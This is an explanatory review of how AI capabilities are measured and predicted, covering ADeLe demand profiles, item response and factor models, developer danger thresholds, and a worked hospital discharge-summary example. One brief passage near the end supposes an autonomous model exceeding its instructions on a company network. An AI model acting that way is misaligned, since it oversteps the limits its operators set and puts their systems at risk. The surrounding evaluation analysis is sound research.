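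ADeLe's advantage over GPT-4o's single difficulty rating doesn't settle the question either. The single rating ranks items in the same order of difficulty for every model. ADeLe's 19 measures could predict better because the order differs between models, or because they estimate a shared order more accurately than one quick rating does.

### A direct comparison on unseen questions

The closest published comparison is *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026). They kept 11 "scenarios" from HELM's results, such as mathematics and factual questions from Wikipedia, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. Within each scenario, they trained on four fifths of the questions and predicted the answers to the rest, repeating this five times so that every question was held out once.

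Their method uses a language model of the BERT type to turn each question's text into a list of numbers. A small neural network then converts the list into a few item properties, φ, which combine with the AI model's abilities, u:

log odds of success = α + u₁φ₁ + u₂φ₂ + …

Here α is the AI model's general level in that scenario. The one-ability baseline, from Truong and colleagues (2025), also estimates difficulty from the question's text but uses a single difficulty b, so the log odds are α − b. Another baseline fits separate weights for each AI model directly to the numbers representing the question's text, without shared abilities. The simplest baseline uses only the AI model's average accuracy.

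Shang and colleagues calculate AUROC in two ways. They measure how well the predictions rank the AI models that answered each question, and how well the predictions rank the questions for each AI model. The first is closer to what component studies explain, and the second is what ADeLe reports.

When ranking AI models on a question, the method with several abilities consistently beats both the one-ability formula and average accuracy. These two baselines are effectively the same, because the one-ability formula ranks the models in the same order for every question, and that order matches average accuracy if all the models answered the same training questions. The result is still good evidence that the best model depends on the question, even within a single scenario.

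The researchers claim only that their method "remains competitive" in most scenarios when ranking questions within one AI model. ADeLe uses its 18 scales for this ranking, but using several abilities doesn't clearly improve it here. The same questions may mostly be hard for all the AI models, or the text's numbers may not contain enough information to show where the models differ.

All of these results are 90th percentiles, meaning that only a tenth of the questions, or a tenth of the AI models, have a higher AUROC. This makes the results look better than a typical case, especially for single questions. Suppose that only one AI model answers a question correctly. A random ranking is equally likely to place that model anywhere, so the AUROC is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the 90th percentile over many such questions would be about 0.9. A method can also have a higher 90th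 percentile because its results vary more, even if it is no better on average. Means or medians would make the comparison much easier to interpret.

The researchers also trained their method on one scenario and tested it on another. Rankings of AI models sometimes carried over well, for example from the short deduction puzzles in bAbI to several other scenarios. Rankings of questions within an AI model mostly didn't carry over, and their AUROC was close to 0.5 even at the 90th percentile, so the predictions were little better than chance for the great majority of AI models.

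We would expect this pattern if general ability carried over between scenarios but the relationship between a question's wording and its difficulty did not. It also fits ADeLe's finding that word embeddings couldn't rank items from new benchmarks. Demand ratings did much better in that test, so the failure may come from the text features rather than from using several abilities. Shang and colleagues tested only their own method across scenarios, so we can't tell from their results whether a single ability would have done better or worse. They warn against using such predictions in place of testing on representative data.

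*Beyond Scores* (2026) also predicts answers to unseen items, using mathematics questions from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH500. It labels each item with the specific abilities it needs and calculates a separate AUROC for each of 41 models. The paper reports that its multidimensional predictions are significantly better than those from average accuracy or standard item response theory, both of which have an AUROC of exactly 0.50.

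Those baselines were bound to get that score because the paper gives every unseen item the same difficulty and discrimination. The multidimensional formula still distinguishes items by their labels. The comparison therefore shows that the labels contain information about difficulty, but not that models need several abilities. A fairer baseline would use the same labels to estimate one difficulty for each item.

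### How many components predict missing scores

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how many components best predict held-out benchmark scores. Its data cover 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with many scores missing. The researchers hid some of the known scores, filled in the matrix using different numbers of components, and compared the estimates with the hidden scores. The error was lowest with two components and rose with more, both for raw percentages and for scores on the logit scale.

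This supports using a second component but not a profile with many components, at least for predicting benchmark averages. The paper concludes that the matrix behaves as "an effectively rank-2 prediction problem". That wording is careful, because the best number of components for prediction can be smaller than the number of real abilities. A third component would require estimating 217 more numbers, one for each of the 84 models and 133 benchmarks. With many scores missing, errors in those estimates could outweigh the benefit. A matrix with fewer missing scores might support more components.

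The paper also holds out a group of newer models and predicts their missing scores from older models' scores and a few known scores for each new model. This test is closer to what an evaluator needs when a new model comes out. Like an observational scaling law, the method still requires older models' results on the target benchmark.

### Factors, components and model size on held-out subtasks

Kearns compares three ways to represent capability, using 4,395 open models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The first is an ordinary factor model, and the second follows Ruan and colleagues in using principal components. The third, the "structured capabilities model", combines factors with scaling laws. It treats each capability as depending partly on the logarithm of the model's parameter count, and it includes an error term for each subtask:

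capability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

The transformation corrects for guessing and puts scores on a logit scale.

The thesis first checks how well the factor models fit existing scores. With transformed scores, the version without parameter count reproduces the correlations slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 (the maximum is 1) against 0.978 for the version with it. But adding parameter count lowers the Akaike information criterion from 222,038 to 218,743, a large improvement for five extra parameters.

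The improvement supports Kearns's argument that size helps explain scores. It doesn't rule out a general ability, because larger models could score higher by having more of it. Removing the effect of size would then also remove some of the real differences in that ability, just as removing the effect of years of schooling would remove real differences in people's knowledge.

The combined model has three large factors. Kearns links the first to simple tasks such as counting objects, the second to tasks that require reasoning steps or a sense of sarcasm, and the third to tracking several changes. Each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before. The factors may be three capabilities that emerge one after another, but a single ability can produce a similar pattern when tests differ in difficulty.

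Suppose three models have abilities of −3, 0 and 3. An easy test has a difficulty of −3 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3.

| Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 50% |

One ability determines every score, but the easy and hard tests correlate at only 0.63 because the easy test mainly separates the weaker models and the hard test mainly separates the stronger ones. A factor analysis of many such tests could produce an "easy" factor and a "hard" factor.

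The logit transformation should remove much of this effect, but it magnifies noise near the guessing rate and near 100%. On a subtask with 250 questions and four options, getting 65 right instead of 63 raises the transformed score by about 1.6 before any rescaling, as does getting 249 right instead of 245. Weak models will often differ by two correct guesses, so some of the separation between easy and hard subtasks could still be an artefact.

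In the second experiment, Kearns holds out each subtask in turn and estimates five capabilities from the other 18. He then uses the 80% of models that score lowest on the held-out subtask to learn how scores on it depend on those capabilities, and predicts the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared errors on the transformed scale. The last column excludes the Temporal sequences subtask and is calculated from the published results.

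| Method | Models used for fitting | Held-out top models | Held-out top models, without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined model, five factors | 0.860 | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Five principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Parameter count only | 1.699 | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The combined model has the lowest average error and beats the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks. But Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), so the abstract's claim of "higher predictive accuracy" is stronger than the evidence supports. About 70% of the total difference comes from Temporal sequences, where the combined model's error is 5.879, compared with 10.087 for the components.

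The published p-value appears to come from a test that treats the two sets of errors as independent samples. A paired test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, is more sensitive because some subtasks are hard for both. On the published errors, it gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still too high to establish an advantage.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The components come from raw scores, the factors come from transformed scores, and only the combined model uses parameter counts. Even a clear win would not show whether the transformation, the error term or the size information was responsible. Computing the components from transformed scores would help separate these explanations.

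Both of the main methods use five dimensions, so the experiment doesn't test one ability against several. Parameter count is a single number, but it is a poor substitute for a general ability estimated from 18 subtasks. When Kearns held out the Geometric shapes subtask, only the first of the five components was meaningfully related to its scores, which suggests that a single component might have done quite well. The experiment needs to include a method that uses one component or one factor estimated from the same data.

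The held-out subtasks are also less new than the term suggests. All 19 are multiple-choice subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, and the method needs results from more than 3,500 models on each one before it can predict the results of the remaining models. This evaluation tests how well the capabilities extend to stronger models, but not how well they predict success on a task that no model has tried.

### A fair test

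A fair test would give every method the same items, demand ratings and past results, and vary only how much information about each model it uses. Each version in the table adds to the one above it.

| Version | What differs between models | What a clear gain over the previous row would show |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Overall level | (Starting point) |
| One ability and a slope | How sharply success falls with difficulty | Some models are less consistent than others |
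| Two or three abilities | Levels in broad areas, such as knowledge and reasoning | Models have different strengths |
| Full profile | Levels on all 18 scales | Finer distinctions improve forecasts |
| Separate predictor for each model | Levels and the way demands combine | The combining rule differs between models |

The one-ability version should estimate difficulty from all 18 demand ratings and unguessability, using a method that can learn combinations of demands, as a random forest does. Otherwise, a fuller profile could predict better just because its predictor was more flexible. The Rasch formula can combine this difficulty estimate with a model's ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses the formula to predict whether AI agents will complete individual coding tasks.

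*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* offers a better formula for the full profile than the generalised mean that Zhou and colleagues tried. The method estimates all of a model's abilities together from its results and the items' demand ratings. It converts each demand level D into a difficulty of e^(λD), so each extra level multiplies the difficulty by the same amount, and then compares the model's ability with that difficulty. If an item's demand on a scale is zero, the model's ability on that scale doesn't affect the forecast. The method also distinguishes tasks on which a strength can offset a weakness from those on which any serious weakness causes failure.

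The researchers would test every version on five kinds of held-out data: random answers, items, tasks, benchmarks and whole model families. The table shows the main published tests that used these kinds of data. The studies in the first three columns concern success on single items, and those in the last compare one dimension with several on overall scores.

| Held-out data | One ability | Several abilities | Full demand ratings or separate predictors | Overall scores |
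|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers or scores | Stewart and colleagues; Paquin and Jain | Stewart and colleagues; Paquin and Jain | None | *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* |
| Items | Shang and colleagues | Shang and colleagues; *Beyond Scores* | Zhou and colleagues; Shang and colleagues | Not applicable |
| Tasks | None | None | Zhou and colleagues | None |
| Benchmarks | None | Shang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | None |
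| Models or families | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | None | None | Ruan and colleagues; *CogBattery* |

Published comparisons of one ability with several at the level of single items cover only new items from familiar benchmarks. No published study appears to compare them on the same new tasks or benchmarks, where ADeLe claims its largest advantage over other predictors. The lack of comparisons on new model families is just as important, because a new training method could produce a model whose strengths don't follow the usual pattern. Existing tests don't show how many abilities an evaluator would need to measure to notice such a model.

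The results should include at least AUROC within each model, AUROC within each item, and the Brier score. The first measures how well the predictor ranks items by difficulty for a given model, and the second measures how well it ranks models on a given item. The Brier score also depends on the level of the probabilities, so it reflects the effect of overall ability, which cancels out of AUROC within each model. For held-out benchmarks, the results should also give AUROC within each model separately for each benchmark.

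Evaluators have to estimate a new model's abilities from some of its answers. Every version of the predictor, whether it uses one ability or several, should get the same number of answers, perhaps 100 in one test and 1,000 in another. A profile with 18 abilities might predict worse than a single ability with 100 answers, because its estimates are too noisy, but better with 1,000. Both results would be useful because evaluators have different budgets.

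ADeLe has 16,108 items but only 20 benchmarks, so a test on held-out benchmarks has closer to 20 independent observations than 16,108, and treating the items as independent would understate the uncertainty. The 15 models come from only three groups, which is far too few for a convincing test on new families. The researchers should also run their methods on simulated data with one ability and check that the full profile doesn't appear to predict better. A second simulation, with known differences in strengths, would show how large those differences must be for the test to detect them.

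Zhou and colleagues could run a first version of this comparison with the 241,620 results they already have. The one-ability predictor would need only one shared difficulty function and a level for each model. A full version would need current reasoning models from many developers, including pairs with similar overall scores but different training, because those pairs are the most likely to show whether one ability is enough.

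## What the evidence implies for designing a capability profile

People use capability profiles to rank models, forecast how the next generation will perform, choose a model for a task, and judge whether a model is dangerous. These uses require different information, so the best profile depends on its purpose.

### Matching the profile to the decision

One number, such as the ECI, is enough to rank models that span several years of progress, but the order of the leading models can depend on which benchmarks the index includes. A ranking should therefore come with uncertainty intervals, and a buyer should treat two leading models whose intervals overlap heavily as roughly tied.

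Two or three components are better for forecasting the next generation's benchmark averages. Ruan and colleagues mostly got their best forecasts with three, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that two predicted missing scores best. Both methods need earlier models' results on the target benchmark. A developer that hasn't trained its model yet also has to predict the components, for example from the planned size and amount of training text.

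Someone choosing a model for a task needs to know which requests it will get wrong, and an average can't show that. Demand ratings have the best published record of predicting these failures, because they can rank items from unfamiliar benchmarks to some extent. But that record doesn't show a buyer needs 18 ability levels for each model. A simpler procedure is to shortlist models by general score, use demand ratings to find the riskiest requests, and test the shortlisted models on a sample of real work.

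Judging whether a model poses a particular danger requires testing for it directly. A general capability index may barely change while cyber ability rises sharply, and forecasts from earlier models are of little use if all of those models failed at the dangerous task.

ADeLe's ability levels are also the wrong threshold for this decision, because they mark the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 3% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who runs the same attack 30 times has a 40% chance of seeing no successes. Tests for danger therefore need many attempts, and the decision should depend on the highest success rate that the results can't rule out.

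### When to add a dimension

A new dimension should improve predictions on held-out data, or change a decision, by more than it costs in measurement error and testing.

For prediction, the benefit depends on how far the new ability departs from what the rest of the profile already implies. Suppose two abilities each have a standard deviation of 1 across models and correlate at r. An evaluator who knows one of them exactly can predict the other with an error variance of 1 − r². Measuring the other directly with n Rasch items, each of which the model has a 50% chance of passing, gives an error variance of 4/n. The direct measurement is more accurate only if

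n > 4 / (1 − r²)

The table applies this formula to correlations that Stewart's group found on HarmBench and Paquin and Jain found on MMLU.

| Abilities | Correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing direct harmful requests, and refusing copyright requests | 0.45 | 6 |
| Refusing direct harmful requests, and refusing those inside a longer scenario | 0.79 | 11 |
| STEM subjects, and other subjects | 0.965 | 59 |

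With only 30 STEM items, an evaluator can estimate a model's STEM ability more accurately from its ability in other subjects than from the items themselves. Adding the items to that prediction lowers the typical error only from 0.26 to 0.21 standard deviations. The 0.21 figure assumes items well matched to the model's ability, which real items rarely are, so the combined error is higher in practice. The prediction also relies on correlations among existing models, which might not hold for models trained with a new method.

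A dimension that hardly improves the average prediction can still be worth having if it changes an important decision. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and has a 2% chance of stopping a release that would have caused $10 million of harm. Its expected benefit is $200,000, even though it changes nothing for 98% of models.

Measurement error reduces that benefit by causing false alarms. If a profile has 18 scales and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 60% of safe models will set off at least one, compared with 14% for a profile with three scales. A developer that saw so many false alarms would either delay most of its safe models or learn to ignore the warnings. Scales that can stop a release therefore need much more testing than scales that only describe a model.

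### Profile schemes in use

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes its AI Capability Indicators in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes another scheme, based on tests of human intelligence. AI developers also set separate thresholds for particular dangers. The table compares these schemes with ADeLe.

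| Scheme | Dimensions | Basis | What it describes | Reported test of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | 9 scales with five levels | Human abilities and expert judgement | The best AI of any kind | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 domains worth 10% each | Theory of human intelligence | One AI system | None |
| Developers' thresholds | One or more for each danger | Particular threats, such as cyberattacks | One model | None against real-world harm |
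| ADeLe | 18 demand scales | Research on people, animals and AI | One model | Held-out items, tasks and benchmarks |

Three of the nine OECD scales concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; and knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale runs from level 1, problems that AI has already solved, to level 5, every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 experts helped develop the scales over five years. They used test results where they could and their own judgement where no good tests existed, as with social interaction.

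These ratings describe the state of the art across all kinds of AI, so no single product has the resulting profile. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, language models led on language and AlphaZero, a game-playing program, led on creativity, both at level 3. Older rule-based systems were rated level 2 on problem solving, ahead of language models at level 1. The OECD finalised these ratings in November 2024, before it had assessed any reasoning models, and planned to update them in early 2026. The problem-solving rating is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

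The OECD designed the indicators mainly for studying work and education. Its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher adapting lessons to pupils' needs. The OECD tentatively judges that this task requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's capabilities with the requirements of whole occupations and finds that AI is closest to those of routine information processing and administrative work. The measure looks five to ten years ahead, so it will be some time before anyone can check it against what happens to those jobs.

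Hendrycks's group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on more than a century of research on human test results. The domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scores 27% overall and GPT-5 scores 57%.

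The profile is more informative than the total. In "A Definition of AGI", GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The paper acknowledges that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and recommends reporting the profile as well.

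*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the total because averaging lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of ability in another. A geometric mean, at the other extreme, would give GPT-5 a score of zero. The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory fixes the domains, but the evaluator still chooses how to weight them, combine the scores, and adapt human tests for machines.

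A classification that works for people may also be a poor fit for AI. When Ilić and Gignac tried to impose four human abilities on language models' scores, the analysis produced impossible estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains are a reasonable checklist of human abilities that a text-only test would miss, but not necessarily a good forecasting tool. The researchers don't test whether the domains predict performance on new tasks, and they say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

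Developers' thresholds have a different purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber ability as a precaution. In September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model and then restricted access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

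Setting a separate threshold for each danger means that a model's poor performance in one area can't offset a dangerous capability in another. A model that could help make a weapon would be no safer if it were bad at mathematics. The main problem with this approach is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, although it has a commercial interest in the result.

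Thresholds are also hard to validate against real harm. If a developer restricts a model it considers dangerous and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. Researchers can more easily check whether scores on cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, such as a full attack on a simulated network.

### An example: summarising medical records

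Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge summaries from patients' records. Each week it has 900 routine records and 100 complicated ones, some with gaps or conflicting entries. The figures in this example are invented.

The model has a high general score and gets 84% of a broad set of test items right. The hospital can infer from the score that this model is probably better than a much weaker one. If the hospital also took the 84% as a forecast, it would expect 160 poor summaries a week but could not predict which ones.

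The OECD scales are also too coarse to settle the question. OECD researchers put summarising information at level 3 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, the level AI had reached. That suggests some AI system can do this kind of work, but doesn't show whether this model will leave an allergy out of a summary.

A demand profile separates the two kinds of record. The table shows four of the ADeLe scales.

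| Scale | Routine note | Complicated record | Model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Applied-science knowledge | 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |

The model's abilities exceed every demand of a routine note but fall short of one demand of a complicated record, which is to recognise what the record leaves uncertain. For example, if the record doesn't say whether a patient still takes a blood thinner, the model might assume the prescription continues.

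To forecast success from the levels, the hospital also needs to know how quickly success falls as demand rises and how the demands combine. If the curves have a slope of 2 and the chance of a good summary equals the lowest of the four probabilities, the model has a 96% chance on a routine note and a 31% chance on a complicated record. With a slope of 1, the chances would be 83% and 40%. The hospital can use the levels alone to identify the riskier records, but not to estimate the error rate reliably.

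With the steeper slope, the hospital would expect about 35 poor summaries of routine notes and 69 of complicated records. Giving the 100 complicated records to clinicians would avoid about two thirds of the model's poor summaries.

These forecasts should only guide the next test, because ADeLe's battery contains little open-ended work of this kind. Clinicians should check a sample of summaries from the hospital's own records. If they checked 300 routine summaries and found 12 poor ones, the estimated error rate would be 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. They should also record how serious each error is, because a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence.

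Microsoft, whose researchers helped develop the method, reports in its overview *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure may be an AUROC on familiar kinds of item rather than a share of correct predictions, and both models' AUROCs were lower on new benchmarks. Even a true accuracy of 88% would be little evidence of how useful the method would be in the hospital's case. If 96% of routine summaries are good, a predictor that approves every summary is right 96% of the time but catches no errors.

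### Tools and reliability

A model's performance can depend heavily on the tools, instructions and software a deployer uses with it, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Yet both general scores and ability profiles usually describe a model's abilities as if they were fixed.

Hendrycks and colleagues call some uses of tools "capability contortions" because they compensate for a system's weakness without removing it. For example, developers use a long context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) in place of long-term memory, and a search tool to reduce invented facts. The researchers argue that such workarounds can create a brittle impression of general ability.

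That is a good reason to test without tools when the aim is to understand the model itself. But the hospital should test the whole system it plans to use, because if a search tool finds the patient's current prescriptions, it doesn't matter that the model would have forgotten them. The hospital should also repeat the test after changing the tools or instructions. A profile should always state which set-up it describes.

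Profiles can also omit reliability, so the same level can represent very different standards. An OECD rating of level 3 means that AI performs robustly and reliably up to that level, while an ADeLe ability of 3 means a 50% chance of success on level-3 items. A hospital that needs 99% success would therefore have to limit a model to tasks well below its ADeLe level. On a single scale with a slope of 2, the chance of success reaches 99% only when the demand is about 2.3 levels below the ability. With a slope of 1, the gap has to be about 4.6 levels. Reporting the demand at which a model succeeds 50%, 90% and 99% of the time would show how its reliability changes with demand, though the 99% figure would need far more test items.

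### What a model tends to do

A model can have every ability a task requires and still fail because of how it tends to behave. The hospital's model might be able to detect that a prescription is uncertain but still tend to give a definite answer. Another model might mark so many details as uncertain that clinicians have to read the whole record anyway.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities help predict such failures. They used 360 questions, half of which couldn't be answered from the supplied text. They prompted each model to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident, then trained random forests to predict its successes from the 18 ADeLe ratings. Adding a rating for the tendency to answer without knowing raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019. Because the questions were chosen to make this tendency matter, such a small gain only modestly supports measuring it elsewhere.

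A second test used six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, none of them designed to measure propensities, and added ratings for risk aversion, extraversion and answering without knowing.

| Test | Average change in AUROC | Models that improved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | +0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |
| New benchmarks | +0.0190 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |

Under the rule for adding dimensions, the ratings aren't worth the effort for familiar kinds of item but may be for new benchmarks. The p-value probably overstates the certainty of the result for new benchmarks, because all 12 models answered items from the same six benchmarks and a quirk of one benchmark could help several models' forecasts at once.

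The gain also doesn't show that a profile needs the models' own propensity levels. The forests received extra ratings of the items, and those ratings might help simply by describing difficulty more fully. A useful control would be to add three more difficulty ratings from the same rating model and check whether they help as much.

Propensities are also easier to change than abilities. On a scale from −3 to +3, GPT-4o's measured risk aversion was −1.34 without a system prompt (standing instructions that a deployer gives a model), so it tended to take risks. When researchers prompted it towards different levels of risk aversion, the measured and prompted levels had a correlation of 0.94, compared with only 0.60 for introversion. Deployers should therefore measure a model's propensities with their own system prompt in place, since its default levels may not apply.

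Propensities matter more for safety when a model acts on its own than when a person directs it to cause harm. If a person asks for help with a cyberattack, the main questions are whether the model can help and whether it refuses. If a model works alone with access to a company's network, its tendency to exceed its instructions also matters. A cyber threshold based only on ability would not distinguish a model that stays within its task from an equally capable one that doesn't.

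### Scales without a natural unit

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures can show which model is better but not how much better. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a rise of one point on the ECI is the same increase in capability everywhere on its scale. This objection applies to profiles as well as single scores.

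The size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose to link capability with scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve would give different distances. According to the essay, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well, with an R² that differs by about 0.004.

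Time horizons are measured in minutes, a familiar unit, but equal gains in minutes still needn't mean equal gains in capability. The 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each extra minute represented the same gain in capability, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

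The objection applies to comparing the sizes of gaps between models, but not to ranking models or predicting their chances of success. Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. Replacing each ability θ with e^θ gives 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The order is the same, and an analyst who adjusts the prediction formula to match will get the same chances of success. But the two gaps between models were equal on the original scale, and on the new one the second is 2.7 times as large as the first.

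Rankings, predicted success rates and thresholds don't require a scale with a natural unit, but claims that progress has doubled in speed do. Averages across the scales of a profile also require one, because averaging counts one level of logic as equal to one level of social cognition. To make its levels comparable, ADeLe links them to the share of people who could answer an item, but that link is still mostly untested.

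Two curves that fit the data from existing models equally well may also give different forecasts for stronger models. Testing the forecasts on such models, as Ruan's group did, is the best check.

Changing the tests creates a similar problem for comparisons over time. The ECI and time horizons both seem to show faster progress from 2024. The essay estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress appear to speed up. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. Evaluators could reduce the problem by keeping some old items in each new version of a test and reporting results with and without the new ones.

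*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* recommends using concrete indicators where possible. For cyber risk, these include recorded incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws. For every thousand summaries, the hospital could count those that clinicians have to correct and the errors that could have harmed a patient.
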